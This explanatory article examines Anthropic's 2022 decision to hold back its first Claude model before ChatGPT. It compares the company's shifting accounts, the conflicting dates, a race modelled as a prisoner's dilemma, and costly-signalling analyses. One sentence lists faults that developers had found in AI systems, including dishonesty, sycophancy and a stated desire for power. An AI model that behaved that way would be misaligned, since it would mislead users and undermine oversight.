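# Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back its first Claude model before ChatGPT

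## What Anthropic had built in 2022 and when the public got it

Claude is an AI model that Anthropic, a San Francisco company, offers as a chatbot and sells to other firms for use in their software. Anthropic trained the first version in 2022 but used it only internally. On 30 November of that year OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left two years earlier, released a similar chatbot, ChatGPT, and set off a rush of investment in AI. Anthropic released Claude to the public on 14 March 2023. It later said that it had feared starting a race, in which each developer hurries and cuts testing because it expects its rivals to do so.

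Anthropic's 2022 decision attracts interest mainly because the company grew so large. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reported that investors valued the company at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. Anthropic still says that it puts safety first, and the 2022 decision is among the oldest evidence for that claim. The details therefore matter, but most accounts are vague about what exactly Anthropic held back and for how long.

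### How a language model becomes a chat assistant

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Engineers train it on huge quantities of text instead of writing its rules by hand. The model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Whenever it predicts the next word badly, the training procedure shifts these numbers slightly to make the same mistake less likely. After enough training, the network can write fluently, do some arithmetic and answer questions, but even its makers cannot fully explain how. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for the magazine TIME, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah on the reason: "we grow them, rather than create them directly."

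Training of this kind produces a model that continues text well but is not yet a good assistant. If someone asks it how to reset a router, it may continue with three more questions like those people post on forums. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, corrects much of this. People chat with the model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. A second model learns from those choices to score new replies by how likely a person is to prefer them. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that score well. Anthropic's researchers published a paper on the method in April 2022. Their paid workers asked for help with ordinary tasks in some conversations and tried to provoke harmful answers in others.

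Anthropic also developed a variant, Constitutional AI, that relies less on human judges. Co-founder Benjamin Mann described the steps on a July 2025 podcast, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). The developer writes a list of principles. The model drafts a reply, then, when instructed, compares it with the principles that apply. If the draft breaks one, the model writes a critique and a corrected version. The developer discards the draft and the critique and trains the model to give the corrected version directly.

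### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022

OpenAI was much better known than Anthropic. It had a $1 billion deal with Microsoft, and in 2020 it had produced GPT-3, a language model versatile enough to interest businesses. Anthropic had no public product, but its founding team had led the work on GPT-3, according to its 2023 strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety*. In 2019, several of the same people had established the "scaling laws," which describe how models improve quite predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data.

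Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's vice president for research until he resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues, including his sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president. The seven founded Anthropic early in 2021, and according to Perrigo, seven more OpenAI staff joined them soon afterwards. The founders have been fairly consistent about why they left. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the transcript of a 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei said the group had come to expect AI to have enormous consequences and did not feel that OpenAI's leadership was serious enough about building it properly. Mann recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used to say the company had three "tribes" (safety, research and startup) that had to keep one another in check. This seemed to Mann the wrong way to run an organisation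 whose stated mission was to make advanced AI safe.

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had roughly 50 people. It had raised $580 million that April in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, according to Singh's *Anthropic*, a November 2026 retelling for the Indian magazine Open. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed nineteen days before ChatGPT came out.

It is hard to say how ready Anthropic was to serve customers in the summer of 2022. In a March 2022 interview quoted in *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak's page of research notes, Daniela Amodei called the company a "focused kind of research bet" on AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Mann said in 2025 that he had started the product team from scratch and had to persuade the whole company that it needed a product, but he gave no year for this. Anthropic had nevertheless intended to release its systems before 2022.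 Its May 2021 funding announcement, also in Matuschak's notes, set out a plan to make fundamental research advances and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people," so the 2022 decision was about the timing of deployment.

### The withheld model

Anthropic's own description of the first Claude takes up two sentences of *Core views*, which the company published on 8 March 2023, six days before Claude's launch. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. It added that it had since begun to deploy Claude, as the "gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed.

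The last remark, that the gap had shrunk by March 2023, implies that Anthropic believed its 2022 model was clearly ahead of the public frontier, meaning the most capable models that outsiders could use. Perrigo's reporting is consistent with this. Amodei thought the new chatbot was far more powerful than anything he had seen before, and the team that built it was in awe. But these are the impressions of people with a stake in the company, gathered by a reporter two years after the event, and no published measurement accompanies them.

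*Core views* gives the size of GPT-3, more than 173 billion parameters, but not the size of Claude. It also includes no test scores for the withheld model and no findings from the internal safety testing. These omissions follow from a policy described in the same document. Anthropic generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress in the field, and it tries to be careful even about demonstrating what a frontier model can do. As a result, nobody outside the company can check how far ahead the withheld model was.

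The missing safety findings matter more because Anthropic gives safety as part of its reason for waiting. At the CFR event, Amodei said that the technology was so new that "we weren't sure of the safety properties", but he did not say that testers had found a particular danger. *Core views* lists faults that developers had already met in AI systems, including toxicity, bias, dishonesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a stated desire for power. It presents these as problems of the field and does not link any of them to the first Claude.

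Anthropic's April 2022 paper on human feedback covers models of up to 52 billion parameters, less than a third the size of GPT-3. This shows the scale at which the company was training chat assistants that spring, but *Core views* does not connect the figure to Claude, so it should not be read as Claude's size. A second paper, in December 2022, introduced Constitutional AI. *Claude now in Slack*, a post-launch announcement from Anthropic, credited the released Claude's behaviour to techniques of that kind. The spring 2022 version may have had only the earlier training with human feedback.

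It is also uncertain whether customers received the same model. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, a February 2026 report on a podcast interview, quotes Amodei calling the 2022 system "an early version of Claude, Claude 1." *Core views* refers to a "first version", which implies later ones. Most of a year passed between training and launch, and Anthropic probably kept improving the model during that time, since improving assistants was its main work. Saying that the withheld model was released in March 2023 is a simplification, because the public version may have differed a good deal from the one Anthropic had in summer 2022.

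### From training to release

Anthropic trained the model, and staff began to use it for research. Over the summer the company considered releasing it. Singh writes that employees debated the question on Slack, the workplace messaging program, and that some argued a public Claude would give other labs a strong reason to rush out their own chatbots. He names no source for the exchange, so his account of it is weak evidence. Amodei decided against a release and had the internal safety testing continue. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, and anyone with a browser could try it.

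Anthropic next gave Claude a limited release, which means making a model available only to chosen partners or testers. By the launch, a handful of companies had been trying Claude "for months", as Singh put it, among them the workspace software maker Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. It is unclear from that phrase whether the first partner got access before or after ChatGPT appeared. The tests were already under way when Anthropic wrote on 8 March that it had "begun deploying" Claude.

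Claude's general release is usually dated to 14 March 2023, but that launch was narrower than ChatGPT's. Anthropic dealt mainly with businesses at first, and it didn't open its public chat website, claude.ai, until July 2023, about seven months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### The dates that conflict

Claude launched 104 days after ChatGPT, and both launch dates are firm. Accounts of what happened before ChatGPT's launch rely on recollection and do not match. The table compares them, treating spring as March to May and calculating intervals from the two launch dates.

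| Source | What it dates | Date or length given | Before ChatGPT | Before Claude's launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Training of the first Claude | "spring of 2022" | 6 to 9 months | 9½ to 12½ months |
| Perrigo, 2024 | End of training, and the decision | Summer 2022, "some three months" before ChatGPT | About 3 months | About 6½ months |
| Amodei at CFR, 2025 | Length of the delay | "roughly six months" | About 2½ months | About 6 months |
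| Amodei in Tech Newsday, 2026 | Time the world gained | "a few months" | A few months | Not applicable |

Another date, March 2022, sometimes turns up in retellings under Mann's name, together with the detail that staff and friends were already using Claude inside Slack. Mann's July 2025 interview contains neither, although he talks there at some length about the company's early days. March would fit "spring of 2022" well enough. Until someone produces the original remark, it carries little weight. (The Slack app that Anthropic announced to the public is a different and later thing.)

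Anthropic made the decision in late summer 2022. One account places it three months before ChatGPT, at the end of August, and the other places it six months before Claude's launch, in mid-September. The accounts qualify these figures with "some" and "roughly", so the two dates are consistent. Amodei's "few months" also fits. He was describing the time the world gained before the race began, from when Anthropic could have launched to when OpenAI did, which is about three months by Perrigo's dating.

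The end of training is harder to date. Anthropic wrote that it trained the first Claude in the spring, but in Perrigo's account the company had "just finished" training it in the summer, when Amodei had to choose whether to release it. Both could be true if the company built the underlying model in the spring and continued training it with human feedback into the summer, since that stage has no natural end. The magazine may also have condensed events that took longer. Anthropic's statement deserves more trust on this point because it was written closer to the events and comes from the people who did the work, but it gives only the season. There may also have been no single moment of decision. *Core views* describes a choice to put safety research first, which sounds like a policy that held from the spring onward, while TIME describes a dilemma in the summer.

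The public waited between nine months and a little over a year if we count from the spring. Amodei's figure of about six months counts from the late-summer decision. The longer count overstates what Anthropic gave up by choice, because a company normally needs some time after training a model to test it and build a service around it.

If the late-summer date is right, more than half of the six-month delay came after ChatGPT launched on 30 November, when Anthropic could no longer be the company that started the race. Fear of going first can therefore explain only the eleven to thirteen weeks before that launch. In the 2026 interview, Amodei passed over the later period quickly, saying that someone else had launched, the arms race had begun, and "now we can release our model". The release came 104 days after ChatGPT's. Testing with partners accounts for some of that time, and turning a research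 system into a product customers would pay for perhaps does too.

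## Anthropic's account: a release given up to avoid starting a race

Anthropic's leaders have publicly explained the 2022 decision at least four times: in the company's strategy essay of March 2023, in a magazine interview in 2024, at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in 2025 and on a podcast in February 2026. Each time they described a deliberate choice to wait, but the reasons they gave changed. The best-known reason is now the fear of starting a race, which the company did not mention in what it wrote about Claude in 2023.

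### March 2023: a model for research

*Core views on AI safety* came out fourteen weeks after ChatGPT. Its two sentences on the first Claude are in a passage about "capabilities" research, Anthropic's name for work that makes models better at tasks in general. Anthropic explains its policy of keeping most of that work private and being careful about demonstrations, then brings in Claude, more or less as an example, and writes that the company had decided to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments".

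A strong model was useful to Anthropic even without customers, because the company's plans for safety research went beyond inspecting a finished product. Anthropic argued that some safety techniques work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI and debate (a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge). It also wanted to see how safety methods change as models grow, and to collect convincing evidence if large models turned out to be very dangerous.

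Anthropic acknowledged a difficulty in its argument. Researchers can't study the strongest models until someone builds them, and building them may hasten the technology that worries the researchers. Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous systems, but added that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Training Claude but not releasing it was a compromise between these aims, since Anthropic could study an advanced model without showing competitors what it could do.

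The compromise made less sense as other companies caught up. A demonstration reveals the most when outsiders have seen nothing comparable, and much less once they can use something nearly as good. This is probably why Anthropic said it began deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and public models had shrunk.

In the essay's opening summary, Anthropic warned that rapid progress "may trigger competitive races" in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems, but it did not connect the warning to Claude. A reader in March 2023 could have worked out that Anthropic feared a race, but not that this fear had kept a chatbot off the market.

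### 2024 and 2025: the race comes forward

Perrigo interviewed Amodei for TIME in May 2024, when the industry had been racing for well over a year. According to Perrigo, Amodei had two worries in the summer of 2022. He feared the possible consequences of releasing such a powerful system, and he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous ones. Perrigo paraphrases both worries. He had spent three days at Anthropic's offices and talked to Amodei and nine senior employees, so he may have heard the story from several people, but he does not say who told him what.

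Amodei said of the decision, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was not "totally clear-cut". Perrigo found this hesitation understandable because the race had begun anyway and, by Perrigo's estimate, the wait had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

Perrigo also mentioned that ChatGPT's release had the benefit of alerting regulators to a danger Amodei had worried about for years. By July 2023, Amodei was telling US senators that AI capable of large-scale destruction could exist as soon as 2025. If it took a popular chatbot to get governments' attention, then keeping every chatbot private would have had a downside for safety too. Amodei did not make this argument in the interview, but it is a decent non-commercial reason to doubt that restraint was plainly right.

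At the 2025 event, CFR president Michael Froman told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission marketing, and asked for specific examples. According to CFR's transcript, Amodei cited the 2022 decision to delay Claude as one of four examples. He also said that Anthropic had funded years of research into the inner workings of models when that research had no commercial value, had developed Constitutional AI, and had been the first company to publish a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties stronger models to stronger safeguards.

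Amodei said Anthropic delayed the release because it was unsure of the safety properties of such a new technology and unsure that it wanted to be "the ones to kind of kick off a race". He thought waiting had "real commercial consequences" but had set the company's culture. The cultural benefit was new. It concerns how Anthropic's staff would behave later, and would hold even if the delay had no effect on any other company.

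The doubt about safety is hard to reconcile with something Amodei said later in the same conversation. He told Froman that researchers can attack a model before its release and government institutes can test it, but nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". If he is right, internal testing in 2022 could have caught common faults and given engineers time to correct them, but it could not have settled whether the model was safe. To find the other faults, Anthropic would have needed users, perhaps a small number at first, whom it could watch closely.

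Other people at the company have said less about its reasons. Mann recalls having to talk his colleagues into having a product at all, which suggests that many of them felt no urgency about launching one. That would be a different motive from fear of a race. Singh's unsourced account of the Slack debate closely fits the race explanation, but he published it after Amodei had given that explanation several times, so it can't independently confirm it.

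### February 2026: the price

Amodei gave his most emphatic version on *WTF Is*, the podcast of the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, quoted him at length. He said Anthropic had held back an early Claude because it worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build these systems safely. He stated this motive without the hedges he had used in 2024 and 2025, though he still said "probably" about the results.

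He also described the situation in 2022 as a "one-time overhang". In AI, an overhang is usually an existing ability that people have not yet put to use. According to Amodei, Anthropic and "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the new models were, but the public could not. The first company to release such a model would reveal this to everybody, which could happen only once. That helps to explain why Amodei treats the first launch as different in kind from every later one. Because other companies could also see how powerful the models were, Anthropic never had sole control over when the race would start.

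Amodei then said that waiting was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". As at CFR, he told the story as one of several examples of Anthropic acting against its own interests. The others were its positions on chip policy, which had angered some of its suppliers, and its public disagreements with the US administration over AI regulation.

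He told Kamath that the decision was "well documented", but didn't name a document. The most useful document would date from before 30 November 2022, when Anthropic could not have known that a rival would release a chatbot first or how well that launch would go. Neither Perrigo nor NDTV quotes anything that early. *Core views* is the earliest of the four statements, and it was written after the launch. An older record may well exist, if only in the company's internal messages.

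### How far the statements agree

The table shows which considerations appear in each statement. A dash means that a consideration is absent.

| Consideration | *Core views*, March 2023 | TIME, 2024 | CFR, 2025 | Podcast, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model for safety research | Main reason | Continued safety testing only | – | – |
| Not demonstrating frontier abilities | General policy | – | – | – |
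| Doubts about this model's safety | – | Yes, in Perrigo's words | Yes | – |
| Fear of starting a race | General warning, not tied to Claude | Yes, in Perrigo's words | Yes | Main reason |
| Commercial cost | – | Perrigo's estimate | "real commercial consequences" | "very commercially expensive" |
| Why release became acceptable | Smaller gap to public models | – | – | The race had already begun |

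The policy on demonstrations and the fear of a race are more closely related than they appear in the table. Anthropic avoided demonstrations because it did not want to speed up progress in AI, and a striking demonstration does so partly by making other companies hurry. A chatbot launch is about as public a demonstration as a company can give. Amodei's later explanation may simply restate the 2023 policy in plainer words and add the worry that companies in a hurry test less.

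Timing may also explain some of the difference. When Anthropic published *Core views*, it was days from launching a competitor to ChatGPT. If it had written then that it feared starting a race, readers would have asked why it was now joining one. This is a guess about motive, but the motive would be an ordinary one, and the explanation doesn't require Anthropic to have changed its mind.

Anthropic could hardly have dwelt on the financial cost in March 2023, when it had yet to launch Claude and could not know how much money it would lose by being second. The cost was also a consequence of the decision rather than a reason for it. Amodei stressed it more as the consumer market grew, in conversations where he was trying to show that Anthropic acts on its principles.

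The explanations of why Anthropic could eventually release Claude are harder to reconcile. In 2023 the company cited the capabilities of public models, and in 2026 Amodei cited the behaviour of rivals. If OpenAI had launched a hugely popular chatbot that was much weaker than Claude, Anthropic could have released Claude the next day under the 2026 reasoning, because the race was on, but should have kept waiting under the 2023 reasoning, because Claude would still have shown competitors something new. ChatGPT both started the race and narrowed the gap between public models and Claude, so what happened cannot show which consideration governed the choice.

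Doubts about the model's safety fit neither explanation well. Anthropic learned nothing about its own model's faults from OpenAI's launch. If those doubts had decided the matter, the release should have depended on test results, and Anthropic cites none in these statements. Amodei still talked about safety on the podcast, but his concern had shifted from the faults of one chatbot to the time available for building AI systems safely.

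The statements do not contradict one another, but their emphasis changed considerably. A company can want a model for research, worry about its faults and fear a race all at once, and fifty employees will have weighed these concerns differently. The race motive has weaker support than its fame suggests. The first of the four statements to name it as the reason for withholding Claude dates from 2024, nearly two years after the decision, and the evidence from then on is mostly Amodei's recollection.

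### Amodei's prisoner's dilemma

Amodei told Perrigo that the decision resembled a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Police question two prisoners separately and offer each a better deal for betraying the other. Each prisoner does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a powerful chatbot they have not released. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. They combine a company's profits with its share of the damage if the whole industry starts to hurry. Each cell lists A's result first, then B's.

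| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 5 by releasing, because it then has the market to itself. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and for B too, because the table is symmetrical. Both companies therefore release and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back.

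If A holds back anyway, on principle, B still compares 3 for waiting with 5 for releasing, and releases. A's sacrifice has not made waiting more attractive to B, and it has raised B's reward for releasing from 1 to 5, since B no longer faces a competitor. A ends up with 0, so one company's restraint fails here even when it is sincere.

A delay is less likely to last when more companies could release a chatbot, because it ends as soon as one of them does. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could also see what the models could do. If three companies each have an 80 per cent chance of holding back for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all three do so is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. With five companies it falls to 33 per cent.

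Anthropic's reported behaviour does not quite match the table. A company with those payoffs would have released Claude in the summer of 2022, but Anthropic, by its own account, preferred to hold back while others did and was willing to release once another company had. That would make sense if it disliked starting a race so much that releasing first was worth only 2 to it rather than 5. It would then hold back if its rival held back, because 3 is more than 2, and release if its rival released, because 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this pattern an assurance game, or stag hunt. Two companies with such preferences could both keep their chatbots private if each trusted the other to do so.

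Trust of that kind is hard to build in secret. A rival would have had to know that Anthropic had a working chatbot, was holding it back and would keep doing so, but *Core views* appeared only after ChatGPT. Knowing this might not have changed what a rival did. A rival with the ordinary payoffs in the table would have released anyway, and perhaps sooner if it knew that a competitor was close behind.

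Amodei therefore told Perrigo that he wanted to "change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma". In the example, some outside force could do this by taking 3 points from any company that releases a model hastily. Releasing would then bring 2 points if the rival holds back and −2 if the rival releases, while holding back would still bring 3 and 0. Both companies would do better by waiting, even if they were not virtuous and did not trust each other. Any penalty greater than 2 points would have the same effect.

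Laws or customers could impose such a penalty. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of policy, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "in business that a safer technology makes more money". If buyers prefer carefully tested models, companies that rush lose sales. Amodei hoped that the RSP would push competitors to make similar commitments and in time inspire binding regulation. Anthropic calls this strategy a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

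Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI think tank, was not satisfied with that. He told Perrigo that commitments of this sort "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that governments had to provide rules so that companies did not set their own thresholds. The payoff table supports his view, because a company with a voluntary policy is still choosing to hold back. The policy changes the payoffs only if the company would lose customers, staff or reputation by breaking it.

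The strategy is also in tension with the 2022 decision. To influence its rivals by example, Anthropic has to stay among the leading developers and sell its models, and some critics told Perrigo that its work on frontier models adds to the pressure on everyone else. Amodei saw no contradiction. He argued that the dangers of AI are "an empirical question", and that answering it means building and studying powerful systems. *Core views* contains much the same argument. That argument explains why Anthropic trained Claude, but it does not show that Anthropic also had to sell it.

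### What the founders told investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. In the introduction to his article that month, Singh wrote that the founders had told investors of "one decision they're prepared to make all over again". The introduction does not name the decision. It may be the decision to keep Claude from the public for fear of starting a race, which Singh described a few lines earlier, but this is unconfirmed.

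Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before such a sale, is dated 26 October. Neither its cover pages nor those of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, mention the withheld model. Anthropic also published a founders' letter on its website for the share sale, and a remark like the one Singh describes could well come from that letter. Without the founders' exact words, the remark cannot count as a fifth statement about 2022.

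The cover pages warn buyers that Anthropic may put other things before profit. It is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that the company mostly ran like any other business, but that this structure let it do the right thing when its actions affected outsiders who had not agreed to the deal. Anthropic could defend another costly delay on those grounds, but the wording does not require one.

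In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Amodei had stressed nearly the opposite to Kamath eight months earlier. Potential shareholders have less reason than podcast listeners to welcome hearing that the chief executive once gave up a market. Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow work at the frontier on its own. In his reading, it would accept outside evaluators inside the company regardless of what others did, but further measures would have to apply to the whole industry.

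## The case that the delay was a credible signal of restraint

Amodei and his colleagues benefit if people believe their account of 2022, so that account is limited evidence. Outsiders can instead look at what the company did and what it cost. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, took this approach. Published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it concluded that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by holding Claude back and accepting the loss of future revenue. Toner was also a director of OpenAI at the time, so she had no business reason to flatter a competitor.

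### How a cost makes a claim believable

Most of the study concerns governments, which need to judge each other's intentions about military AI and can end up in an unintended conflict if they judge wrongly. Statements help very little, because a reckless government can promise caution as easily as a careful one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, explains that people can't credibly reveal private information when they have an obvious reason to lie.

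A costly signal avoids this problem. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* gives the usual explanation that actors who care less about an issue will not sacrifice as much for it, so those who do make the sacrifice probably care. Economic sanctions can work this way because they also hurt the country that imposes them.

A delay is a credible signal of restraint only if its expected cost is high enough to deter an ordinary company but not one committed to safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a committed company would give up as much as $80 million to avoid starting a race, and an ordinary company would give up $10 million. If waiting costs $50 million, only the committed company waits, and an observer can tell the two apart. The observer can't do so if waiting costs $5 million, because both companies wait, or if it costs $100 million, because neither does. The cost has to be expected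 when the company makes the choice, because a loss that nobody foresaw could not have deterred an ordinary company from waiting in order to appear committed.

CSET's executive summary defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to keep its word. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner distinguish four kinds, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct can change that cost.

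| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At the start | None | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, over time | None | Continuing to verify AI systems, or to account for the chips in data centres |
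| Reducible | At the start | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret |

### Claude's delay beside ChatGPT's launch

The 2023 paper "Decoding Intentions" examines two cases in which an AI company went beyond public statements. One was the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, a document describing the risks it had found in the model and what it had done about them. The other was Anthropic's decision to delay Claude.

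Researchers received the GPT-4 system card well, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought it had done less to persuade people that OpenAI cared about safety. They attributed this mainly to ChatGPT, released four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, which other OpenAI customers already used widely, and they presumed that this was why OpenAI had not published such detailed safety testing for it. ChatGPT then became a huge success, and competitors hurried to respond. In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of AI products, and that Meta employees were sharing memos that urged faster approvals. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner saw this as the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

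"Decoding Intentions" argues that Anthropic deliberately chose not to turn its technology into a product, to avoid feeding the hype about AI. In the paper's view, Anthropic showed that it did not want to provoke "frantic corner-cutting" by waiting until another company had released something similarly capable. The paper classes the lost revenue as an installment cost, a cost that Anthropic would bear in the future and could not offset.

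That classification is open to question because a costly signal is generally defined by a penalty for backing down, and Anthropic had made no public promise to back down from. If it had launched Claude in September 2022, it would have gained customers without damaging its reputation. The installment category fits better, because each month of waiting meant another month without sales.

Anthropic could also probably have offset the cost eventually. If business customers prefer to buy from a careful company, as Jack Clark was betting, a reputation for restraint can bring in money later. The cost would then be reducible, and an ordinary company might pay it as an investment. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner answered that Anthropic's motive was to promote industry norms, not to recoup its losses through a larger market share. That answer is circular, because it uses the motive to establish what kind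 of cost it was, when the cost was supposed to be evidence of the motive.

The contrast with OpenAI is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular, so the launch is little evidence of whether OpenAI would knowingly have started a race. Anthropic could not have known in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would become, so Perrigo's later estimate that the wait cost billions of dollars probably overstates what Anthropic expected to lose.

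The study lends some support to Amodei's later account. It proposed something close to the race motive about seven months before Perrigo's profile gave it as Amodei's reason. This interpretation may have been an inference from the company's conduct and its general warnings about racing. It may also have influenced how people told the story afterwards.

### Why such a signal is easy to miss

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that signals in general can be noisy and confuse some audiences, that not all of them are intentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. The executive summary adds that officials can misread a signal if they lack the context to assess the technology behind it.

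From outside, a company withholding a chatbot looks the same as a company that doesn't have one. To recognise the delay as restraint, an observer had to know that Claude existed, that it was better than anything on the market and that Anthropic could have launched it. The public learned that Claude existed only from *Core views* and had to take the other two points on trust.

A company's other actions can also overshadow its signal, as ChatGPT overshadowed the system card. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner noted that several signals sent together may reinforce or contradict one another. Anthropic disclosed the delay less than a week before it launched Claude, and the launch was a much bigger story.

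*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper that applies signalling theory to AI developers, suggests considering how a community uses a signal as well as what it literally means. By that standard, the delay had almost no public meaning in 2022 but gained one as people retold the story.

### How far an observer should move

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the delay should change the mind of an observer who believes it was a real choice. A "committed" company is one that will give up advantage for safety, and an "ordinary" company is one that won't. The observer starts by thinking that 30 per cent of AI companies are committed. A committed company in Anthropic's position would delay 80 per cent of the time, and an ordinary one 40 per cent of the time, for reasons of its own such as an unfinished product.

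Out of 100 companies, 30 are committed and 24 of those delay. The other 70 are ordinary, and 28 of those delay. So 24 of the 52 companies that delay are committed. The observer's estimate that a delaying company is committed should rise substantially, from 30 per cent to 24/52, or about 46 per cent. The observer should still think the company is slightly more likely to be ordinary.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 30 to 70. A committed company is twice as likely to delay as an ordinary one (0.8/0.4 = 2), so the odds become 60 to 70, which again gives 46 per cent (60/130). Statisticians call the multiplier the likelihood ratio. The next table keeps the 80 per cent figure fixed and varies how often an ordinary company would delay.

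| Chance that an ordinary company delays | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the delay, starting from 30% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 77% | 89% |
| 20% | 4 | 63% | 80% |
| 40% | 2 | 46% | 67% |
| 60% | 1.33 | 36% | 57% |
| 80% | 1 | 30% | 50% |

The delay is strong evidence of restraint in the top row and no evidence in the bottom row. The money that Anthropic lost matters here only because it affects the two percentages. A large expected loss would deter most ordinary companies from delaying, so a row near the top of the table would apply, while a small expected loss would point to a row near the bottom.

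Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) reported that Google's internal progress on generative AI had matched or exceeded OpenAI's before ChatGPT, but that Google had been more cautious about public deployment because of possible risks and harms. Google is not widely seen as a company that gives up advantage for safety, and its caution weakened once a rival had launched, so its example suggests that ordinary companies delayed fairly often in 2022. However, Google had a very profitable search business to protect, while Anthropic had no customers to lose. OpenAI was more similar to Anthropic, and it launched. Because the two comparisons point in opposite directions, an observer could reasonably put the chance that an ordinary company would have delayed anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

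The calculation also assumes that the observer saw a delay, but the public saw only a company's report of one, months later. Suppose that 14 more of the 70 ordinary companies had nothing ready in 2022 but afterwards described this as a choice. The number of ordinary companies claiming restraint rises from 28 to 42, and the estimate falls to 24/66, or 36 per cent. This possibility should count for less in Anthropic's case, because Perrigo describes a working model that impressed the team that built it. But the late disclosure still makes the signal somewhat less credible, since nobody outside the company could check the claim during the delay.

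### Who could have noticed in 2022

Anthropic's staff were best placed to judge the signal, because they used the model and knew that the public could not. For those who had left OpenAI over its attitude to safety, passing up a launch would have been good evidence that their new leaders were different. Amodei's claim at CFR that the delay set the company's culture best fits this audience. An effect on staff would also explain why he still values the decision even though it failed to prevent the race. However, outsiders cannot easily inspect a company's culture, and staff who argued over the release helped make the decision.

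The delay was less clearly a signal to investors. It could not have helped with the April 2022 funding round, which came before the decision. Anthropic would need more money later, but most investors would worry about a company that held back a finished product, though one who backed it for the sake of safety might have been reassured. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an online forum discussion that followed the release of Claude 3 in 2024, one participant summarised a claim by the investor Dustin Moskovitz that Amodei had committed to him not to "meaningfully advance the frontier". If Amodei did say this, holding Claude back would have been a way to show he meant it. But this is a second-hand summary of a private conversation, and it does not establish that Moskovitz knew about the withheld model in 2022.

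If the aim was to prevent a race, rivals were the most important audience. They were also the hardest to reach, because Anthropic could not show them its restraint without revealing a chatbot that might make them hurry. It could have tied its hands by publicly promising to keep its chatbot private until someone else launched one. This would have been a far stronger signal in CSET's terms, because breaking the promise would have been embarrassing, but it would also have publicised the chatbot. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner recognised this kind of tension between transparency and security, and argued that developers can choose how and to whom they reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it. Anthropic might, for instance, have shown the model in confidence to a government agency or an independent researcher. Competitors would have learned nothing, and an outsider could have confirmed Anthropic's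 account from the start.

### A choice with no audience

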